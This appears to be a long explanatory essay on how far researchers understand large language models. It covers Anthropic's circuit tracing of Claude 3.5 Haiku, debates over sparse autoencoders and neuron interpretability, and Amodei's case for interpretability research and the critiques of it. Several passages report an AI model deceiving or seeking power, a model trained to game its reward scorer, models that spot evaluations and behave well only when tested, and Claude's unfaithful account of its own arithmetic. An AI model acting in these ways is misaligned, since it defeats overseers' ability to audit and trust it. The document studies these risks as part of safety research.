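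Casper admired the experiments but thought Anthropic was overselling them. He complained that the company relied on hand-picked examples, did not submit its work to peer review and had not shown that its methods beat simpler ones at any practical task. He wondered whether the programme might be better explained by "safety washing", meaning research that serves mainly to make a company look safe. He argued that Anthropic's publicity "seems to have led to" a policy memo that dismissed safety advocates by claiming interpretability was solved. A commenter identified the memo as Andreessen Horowitz's and quoted the relevant sentence.

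Casper's scorecard suggests he was only fairly mildly disappointed. Before the paper came out, he listed ten things it might achieve and gave each a probability. He later judged that it had achieved three and scored it −0.74, under a rule that amounts to subtracting the sum of the probabilities from the number of achievements. He had therefore expected about 3.74 achievements. He complained more strongly about how Anthropic described the results.

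The commenter who had quoted the firm's sentence called the criticism unfair. Anthropic's team might have made dubious claims about how much its work helped safety, this commenter wrote, but the team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. The commenter quoted Chris Olah, who leads the team, telling the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead". A second commenter wrote more bluntly that the firm was telling "bald faced lies to major governments" and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype.

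Casper accepted these points as "basically fair" but did not drop the argument. If people in government believe that researchers have solved interpretability, he replied, "we have to ask where this misconception came from". He thought that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to it. He suggested that it might be reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, with hostile readers in mind, but acknowledged that this request was annoying and might not be worth it.

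The dates weaken both sides' evidence. Casper quoted a sentence from the May 2024 paper, and Olah's interview appeared the same day. Andreessen Horowitz had written to Biden six months earlier, so neither could have influenced the letter. The relevant publicity is Anthropic's October 2023 announcement that it had used the same tool on a language model with a single layer, while commercial models have dozens.

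Somebody at the firm may plausibly have seen or heard about this announcement and exaggerated it, but the firm never named its source, so the connection is a guess. Casper's own description of Anthropic's publicity also helps the defence. He said that the company and its employees always claim groundbreaking progress and always add that more work remains before interpretability is solved, so anyone who read to the end would have learned that the problem was still open.

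Casper is right, though, that people may repeat a result without its caveats. Newspapers had dropped the qualifications when they reported that Pichai and Altman admitted to not fully understanding their models, and a lobbyist could just as easily do the same with an announcement of progress. More careful writing by Anthropic might have reduced the risk of an honest misunderstanding, but it would not have stopped a firm that was willing to tell legislators something it had not checked.

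Whether the firm lied is harder to establish. Nanda implied that it should have known better, not that it did. Carmack's excuse shows that he signed carelessly, but not what the letter's author believed. Casado's later admission does not establish what he thought in December 2023. The leftover reference to America in the British submission suggests that nobody read these texts very closely.

Other commenters on Casper's post disagreed about whether excitement is harmful. One thought eye-catching results help build interest in the field, and another thought hype usefully attracts criticism. A third was more worried, because one of interpretability's main purposes is to test for subtle and dangerous failures. If people overrate it, they may trust a model because researchers looked inside and found nothing wrong, even though the tools could have missed a problem.

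## What researchers can read inside a model

The Anthropic result that Andreessen Horowitz may have exaggerated in 2023 came from a model with a single layer. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. The paper starts by accepting that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities are mostly "unknown". Like Hinton on television, it compares training to evolution, a simple process that produces very intricate organisms. But it then identifies several of the model's mechanisms in some detail, so it is a good test of how far the claim still holds for the procedures that models learn.

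### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The obvious way to read a network is to check which inputs activate each neuron. Researchers who tried this on an image model found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several kinds of input that seem unrelated.

Language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2023 attempt to automatically explain the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The explanations closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

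The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons could represent three concepts if activity in the first alone meant "cat", activity in the second alone meant "car" and activity in both meant "dog". Anyone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to cats and dogs and might conclude that it had no clear meaning. A picture of a cat in a car would also activate both neurons and be misread as a dog, but that hardly matters if such pictures are rare.

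### Extracting features and tracing their effects

If concepts are spread over many neurons, researchers need to find the patterns of activity that correspond to them. These patterns are the features that Casper's post was about. Anthropic's researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activity inside it, and train a second network to reproduce the work of the model's neurons. In simplified form, they train this second network to make the following score as low as possible:

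score = (reproduction error)² + λ × (total feature activity)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The network therefore learns to describe each piece of text with a few of the many features available to it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, there were 30 million features. Researchers then label a feature by reading passages that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, for instance, researchers call it a Texas feature.

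A list of features does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer, so the researchers next trace how features affect one another on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a smaller, 18-layer model. They replace the neurons with features and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, and hold them fixed.

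With these things fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input, while one with an activity of 2 and a connection of −0.25 subtracts 0.5. The researchers draw these contributions as a network of arrows called an attribution graph. They delete the arrows that make little difference and manually group features with similar meanings.

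The resulting diagram describes the replacement network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate some of the features in Claude itself and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude answers a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate step and isn't just recalling a memorised sentence about Dallas, which would not contain the capital of California.

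### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations and gets 95. People learn a different method at school, which starts from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other route works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

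Neither route could solve the problem alone, and neither involves carrying a 1. The estimate can be fairly rough, since any value between 90 and 100 would pick out the right number ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the last-digit route partly resembles human arithmetic, because many people have also memorised the sums of single digits.

The researchers identified the features' roles by giving Claude all 10,000 addition problems that use two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which problems activated each feature. A feature for sums near a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

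The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the sum again within this longer conversation, they found the same estimating and last-digit features. Gyges used this finding to show that asking a model for its reasons is unreliable.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, so it may not have been lying. Its training text is full of people explaining how to carry, so it can produce that explanation whether or not it describes what happened inside. This is a problem for Altman's argument in Geneva, which compared AI to a person who can explain his own thinking. Claude's explanation was fluent and mathematically correct, and only someone with access to its internal activity could have known that it didn't describe how Claude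 had done the addition.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict the end of an observation that started at minute 6 and would probably last about 39 minutes. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the theory implied.

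This is about as convincing as such evidence gets, but it covers only one step. Claude must first recognise that a citation calls for addition and identify which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how it does this to future work.

### Languages and rhymes

The study is also relevant to a question left open by the *60 Minutes* broadcast about how a model can apply what it learned in one language to another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were central to producing the answer in each language, while separate features represented which language to answer in. By swapping features, they could independently change the language of the answer, get a synonym instead of the opposite, or replace "small" with "hot".

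Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did, which fits the finding that the larger version of PaLM could manage with fewer ready-made translations. The comparison does not show how training produced the shared features, and PaLM is a different model. The interventions were also rather forceful, because the researchers had to set the new features to several times their normal activity to turn opposites into synonyms.

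Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They had expected it to improvise each line and look for a rhyme at the end, since it writes one token at a time. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers forced one of two chosen words into the plan, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because the features they used did not capture the plan.

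### The limits of the method

These successes are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Claude they understand. They say that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

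The work is also slow. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, understanding the graph for a single prompt takes a few hours of human effort, even if the prompt is only tens of words long. Researchers could therefore trace only a tiny fraction of the prompts answered by a chatbot with many millions of users.

Some gaps come from the method's design. Error nodes stand for activity that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another. In the French version of the question about opposites, a crucial step seemed to happen through a change in attention, which the graph could not show. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" to their approach.

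A successful experiment can also mislead, because it may identify a part that matters without showing that the model relies on that part alone. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes research that locates a stored fact by copying activity from one prompt into another. Even with strong evidence that the fact is in one place, researchers can sometimes edit that fact by altering a different place.

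Other laboratories have at least used the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, so the results are probably not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's software.

### Searching for a planted objective

Tracing how a model computes a sum doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Another 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to testing that. Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a model a bad objective and asked other people to find it.

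Developers often train models with an automatic scoring system that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in these systems, such as giving recipes higher marks for including chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model came to do whatever it believed the scoring system would reward, including things its training had never rewarded.

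Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as a customer would, did not find it.

This supports the case for giving auditors full access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also used other methods, such as eliciting telltale behavior from the model and searching its training data. That data contained documents describing the very flaws the model had learned to exploit, and a company looking for an objective that arose by accident might not find such documents. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so it is also unclear how much of the difference came from access and how much from the people involved.

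Evan Hubinger, who worked on that study and leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, was less encouraging in September 2026. "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", Hubinger wrote in a remark that Axios quoted, adding that auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as ones based on interpretability. So the people who audit Anthropic's models still think much of the interpretability research they need has yet to be done.

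### Google DeepMind changes course

In the same month that Anthropic published its study of Claude, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the tools behind much of the work on features. When the team tested them for detecting harmful requests, a much simpler detector did better. This supported Casper's complaint that nobody had shown that these tools beat simpler methods at a practical task. A reader commented on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that DeepMind had come out against sparse autoencoders and Anthropic was now in favor of them.

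The two results are compatible, because a tool can show how a model adds without being the best way to catch a harmful request. Later in 2025, Nanda's team described its new approach as "pragmatic". The team would start from a safety problem and use whatever method worked, without assuming it had to reverse-engineer the whole model first.

DeepMind kept working on feature extraction, though. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying its Gemma 3 models, whose weights are public. Axios describes it as the largest open set of such tools so far. DeepMind compared the tools to a microscope and said it was looking for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is a harmless example.

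Oliver Whang covered the subject for general readers in the *New York Times*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Whang wrote that earlier machines, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, were intelligent in a way, but that there was "no mystery" about what went on inside them. Wladawsky-Berger dates the change to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, recognised objects in images far more accurately than earlier programs. The comparison shows that a machine does not have to be mysterious to be very good at something.

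### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that neurons were tangled, argued that this conclusion was mistaken. Cammarata had studied the image model with Olah and later started the OpenAI project that failed to explain most of GPT-2's neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) introduced Cammarata as the researcher who "helped prove AI was a tangled black box".

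In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons have a sensible function and that researchers had been misreading them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things, but its training history shows how they are connected.

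The essay also reports experiments on the old image model. In the original version, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same, but added architectural improvements that engineers had later developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, these changes should not have helped, because the new model had no more neurons. Smaller versions did not combine unrelated things in one neuron either. They had a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several more specialised ones.

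For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately, and calls these its two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job
- about 7% have two related jobs
- 2–4% are not yet understood

By the most generous measure in the 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. That figure and the new one are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and standards all changed. Cammarata says the new figure depends on the threshold chosen for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing", and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

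Other researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall situation.

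The estimates of 90% and 0.01% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Cammarata is estimating how many parts have a recognisable job, while Hilton is estimating how much of the model's working anybody can explain. In the addition example, the label "sums ending in 5" is a good start, but it leaves out the estimating route and how the two results combine. Somebody could label every part of the model this way and still not know how it works. Hilton's figure does not come from an agreed measure either, and it is hard to see what one would look like.

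Some counterexamples to Cammarata's picture already existed. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into simpler units and illustrates it with three neurons from the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to web page styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The model is very small, and a fuller history might reveal a connection, but mathematical notation and everyday prose have nothing obvious in common.

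Researchers may need to follow only a small share of a model's neurons at once. Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) tested an open model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. According to inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 selected neurons in each layer (7.8%) and set the others to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of the selected neurons hardly mattered for any given token.

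The pseudonymous inneratom-ai then repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still grew, because larger models have so many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. This suggests that complete explanations get longer as models grow, which was roughly Bowman's worry in 2023, though it doesn't refute the idea that each neuron has a clear job.

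Shorter explanations may be possible for particular tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) looks for small groups of neurons that work together in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models. The researchers recorded which neurons most influenced the output for each of ten million prompts, then linked those that repeatedly appeared together.

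One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, helps the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers compared the model's predictions before and after removing neurons, on a scale where zero means no change. Removing the six neurons gave a typical change of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six, plus four neurons that are always active, and removed all the others in the same layers, the typical change was only 0.053. So the six neurons are necessary for the job and, together with the four always-active ones, nearly sufficient in those layers. The paper also cites a 2026 discovery of 28 neurons in a single layer of the same model that carry out addition.

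These results precisely describe a large language model's own neurons, but they concern a one-sentence rule of English in a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Nobody has a similar account of how a leading model writes a program or refuses a request.

### What builders know in late 2026

Laboratory work since 2023 has mainly improved two of the five kinds of understanding: what procedure a model has learned and why it produced a particular output.

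| Sense of "understand" | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Builders know all of it, because they wrote it | Nothing important to the builders, though outsiders often lack the details |
| Why training works | Parts of a theory, such as how to adjust the step size for larger networks | Why large networks do so well on new examples, and a general theory of what they learn |
| The learned procedure | Fragments, such as Claude's two routes for addition, and plausible labels for many features and neurons | How the fragments fit together, and most of what a large model does |
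| A particular output | A partial explanation for some prompts, after hours of work on each | A complete explanation of any one output from a large model, or a reliable way to get one by asking the model |
| Behaviour and abilities in advance | Average error at predicting text, and some specific behaviour | Which abilities a new model will have, and how it will behave in situations nobody has tested |

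## Dario Amodei's essay and the case for interpretability research

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the claim to argue for more research of that kind. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand their own creations, and that they are right to be concerned. Unlike Pichai and Altman, he volunteered the admission and said what he thought should happen next.

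### The argument

Amodei's reasoning has six steps:

1. Developers do not know, "at a specific or precise level", why a generative AI model makes the choices it does.
2. Many of the risks of AI come from this ignorance, or are harder to deal with because of it.
3. Recent research makes it realistic to hope for a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside models, probably within 5–10 years.
4. AI could become enormously powerful before then, as soon as 2026 or 2027.
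5. Nobody can stop AI progress, but people can influence the order in which technologies arrive.
6. Companies, researchers and governments should therefore speed up interpretability research and try to buy it more time.

Amodei makes the narrow version of the claim that nobody understands how these models work. He compares developers to gardeners who choose a plant's species, water and trellis but not the exact shape in which it grows. The laboratory evidence supports this version well.

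Amodei attributes several risks to the opacity of AI models, and he worries most about a model that deceives people or seeks power. Developers can question and test such a model, but he compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He thinks opacity has polarised the debate as well. Nobody can observe a model's deceitful thoughts, so the case for worrying rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. He also mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Developers can discover these only by trial and error, and he hopes that seeing inside the model would let them block all jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also rules out some ordinary uses. For example, lenders must by law explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain.

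Some of these problems depend on opacity more than others. The mortgage problem depends on it directly, because the law requires an explanation. But a model that contains information on how to make a biological weapon is dangerous because it could give users that information, even if researchers understood the model perfectly. Amodei notes that users can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

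His optimism came from Anthropic's work on features and on tracing how they interact. The company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean researchers had found about 3% of them at most. He was still willing to "bet strongly" on what he called an "MRI for AI", a test that would reveal tendencies to lie, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other faults. A developer would scan the model, train it further to fix the problem, then scan it again.

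Amodei warns in a footnote that a developer who trains a model until the scan looks clean may only teach it to look clean on the scan. He wants developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam, which stops measuring anything once the students have seen the questions. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan shows, and that even using the results too often to adjust training would gradually reveal the questions. So the cycle of scanning and treating works only if developers use it sparingly.

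### What he asked for, and what Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei gave a longer timeline of 5–10 years for the full MRI, so he presumably had a cruder tool in mind for 2027.

Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and invited academics to join it, especially neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want the law to require such testing, because the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to say what it should require. He also wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies had a lead of one or two years, he argued,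 they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. He did not ask governments to fund research, though some later did.

Several of these measures would help Anthropic. It already had a published safety policy and a leading interpretability team, and export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei also uses the essay to advertise jobs on the team. He is open about the commercial motive, writing that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations, and that competitors who dislike this should invest in it too. If they did, Anthropic would lose some of that advantage, so self-interest does not fully account for the appeal. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he defended Anthropic's place in the industry by saying that the other companies had copied its safety commitments within a few months.

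Other critics object more to his assumption that nobody can stop AI progress. He wrote that it was "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works. One obvious response is not to build such AI until somebody understands it, and the 2023 open letter had asked for a pause. Amodei compared slowing the market to stopping a freight train "with your toe". He thought a slowdown might be just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger appeared, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

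After Amodei published another long essay on AI risk in January 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls. They disagree mainly about whether companies and countries could coordinate to slow down, and no discovery about the inside of a model would settle that question. Amodei may be right, but he is not a neutral judge, because his company helps set the pace of AI development.

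### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Amodei called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Yann LeCun had argued almost the opposite in 2017, after the AI researcher Ali Rahimi used a prize lecture to compare machine learning to alchemy and complain that researchers relied on methods they could not explain. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before optics, he argued, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He said that blaming AI researchers for their lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot".

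The history of the steam engine supports LeCun. According to Science News, manufacturers and mines already used steam power widely by 1796, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot was born. Carnot published his treatise on heat engines in 1824, and the American Physical Society's *June 12, 1824* (2009) treats it as the start of efforts to state the laws of thermodynamics in precise physical terms. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) adds the example of ships, which people built and improved for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion.

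Others read this history differently. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes that reliable technology typically emerges from theory and that AI has departed from this pattern. Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, objects that the engineers in LeCun's examples were building on natural science, while deep learning began with a metaphor about the brain. His objection has some merit, since early steam engines used atmospheric pressure, which scientists had measured in the 17th century. Still, engineers have often worked without a full theory.

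But Watt's ignorance differed from the kind Amodei describes. Watt had no theory of heat, yet he knew what the boiler, the piston and each valve were for, and when an engine stopped, a mechanic could find the failed part. He was like AI developers who don't know why training works so well, which was Rahimi's complaint, so LeCun's comparison was a suitable reply to him. Amodei was talking about the procedure that a finished model follows, which developers don't understand in the way Watt understood how his engine ran.

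Medicine is a closer precedent. Scientists could not explain how aspirin worked for most of the century after doctors began prescribing it, and they still cannot fully explain how lithium works, though it has stabilised patients' moods for decades. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in 2019 to argue that doctors should not reject an accurate AI system merely because it is a black box. He contrasted medicine with bridge-building, as one of Ruthenis's commenters later did. Medical theories are much less complete than those used to build bridges, so good evidence that a treatment works is often more trustworthy than the explanation of why it works. Surgeons, for example, long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

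London concluded that testing matters more than explanation in such fields, and that regulators should limit each AI system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate.

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient and the clinical trials led to that choice. A doctor who follows a black box does not know which facts the system relied on, and so cannot explain the decision to the patient. Chan would allow such systems when the doctor can independently confirm the advice, or when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose. This is a good argument about what doctors owe their patients, but it is less persuasive about reliability, because researchers could run a trial of the AI system itself, just as they did with lithium.

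London also called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that preferring accurate black boxes could be the lethal prejudice instead, because a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. However, *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) reports that clinicians seem to become worse at catching a model's major errors when the model comes with explanations.

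Aspirin is not an exact precedent either, because chemists understood the drug itself, a small molecule. They knew its structure and how to make it, but could not explain its effect on the human body, which nobody designed. Amodei could therefore say that AI is the first case in which people have made something whose own inner workings they do not understand.

Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "unprecedented" in the history of technology is too strong unless "technology" covers only machines. Plant breeding is a counterexample, since people bred plants long before the science of genetics existed, and Amodei's own comparison of AI to a growing plant suggests it. In a footnote, he also lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the many systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A more defensible claim is that no earlier machine did so many kinds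 of work without its makers being able to explain how.

The older cases are also less reassuring than they look. Doctors have built up a century of experience with aspirin because the molecule has stayed the same, while AI companies keep replacing their models with new ones that people have hardly used. Doctors also prescribe a drug for particular conditions, whereas people give a chatbot almost any task they can think of. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) says society takes on this kind of debt when it relies on answers it cannot explain, and warns that the debt is "compounding quickly" in AI.

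Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, and could then behave well only during the test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish records of AI systems being tested from records of their real use. It scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

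### Nanda's doubts about catching deception

Many critics who work on AI safety accept that developers do not understand their models, but doubt that interpretability can do what Amodei hopes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity in May 2025, Nanda (2025) explained why he no longer believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He originally framed the post as a refutation of Amodei, but after rereading Amodei's essay he added a note that it had not explicitly made so strong a claim.

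Nanda used to be convinced by the argument that a clever deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal thoughts seems much harder, so people should look at the thoughts. He now thinks this holds tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers can misread what the tools find. Nobody has a correct account of how a large model works to check the results against. A sufficiently capable AI might even learn to think in ways the tools cannot read.

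Proving that something is absent may be the hardest task of all, because an auditor who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one in a part of the model that nobody understands. Nanda asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be safe. By "high reliability" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he does not expect any existing line of research to achieve that for a superintelligent system. He is less sure about what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

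His alternative is to combine several imperfect methods. If two methods each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous models will get past both. The second method adds nothing, however, if it misses the same models as the first. Interpretability could therefore be valuable even if it is no better than other tests, provided it fails in different cases. Researchers might, for example, alter a model's internal activity so that it does not detect that it is being tested, then watch what it does.

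In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors for a particular kind of activity inside a model. Probes take little compute, so they can run all the time and trigger a more careful check when they find something. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of interpretability that Nanda once dreamed of is "probably dead". In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise evaluations, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity had proved more effective than more complex methods.

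Nanda and Amodei disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic aims to detect most problems by 2027, and it could succeed even if Nanda is right that nobody can be almost certain of catching the worst one. Nanda is also more hopeful about exposing a deceptive model than about confirming that an honest one is honest, which fits Amodei's hope for "smoking gun" evidence. But a tool that finds most problems could still miss a model that is good at hiding, which was the danger Amodei worried about most.

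### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case for spending less

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that funders should put less money into the research that Amodei wants to expand. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, so he takes the risks of AI seriously.

Their main argument, like Bowman's in 2023, is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model. Any summary will also tend to leave out rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those cases are often the risky ones.

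The first part of this proves less than it seems to. "It adds up prices" is a short, useful explanation of Marr's cash register, even though the sentence can't do the register's job. An auditor may need to know only whether a model is lying, and that answer could be short even if a complete account of the model would be very long. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a good summary of how a model usually reasons might leave out the one situation in which it does something terrible.

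Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record, and they call the returns from a decade of its work "roughly nonexistent". One popular technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. Researchers found that the highlights barely changed when they set some of the model's layers to random values, so the technique apparently was not showing what the model had learned. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months working out how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, the parts they had identified explained less of the model's performance.

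They exaggerated one piece of evidence in the newsletter edition of their article, where they wrote that Google DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The website edition correctly mentions only sparse autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for broad patterns across many neurons, such as a pattern for honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They point out that a real MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so Amodei's metaphor suits their approach better than his. They also say that the attention the field gets should reflect its record and not mainly "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".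 This worry is reasonable for a small field with one very prominent sponsor, but Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he too is recommending his own line of research.

Three months later, Potts (2025) replied to objections of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argued that neural networks should be easier to study than biological systems, because people designed them and can study them as closed, deterministic systems, yet "the biologists seem undaunted". Potts also gave examples of interpretability leading to better models. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing networks to find an image classifier that outperformed all earlier ones.

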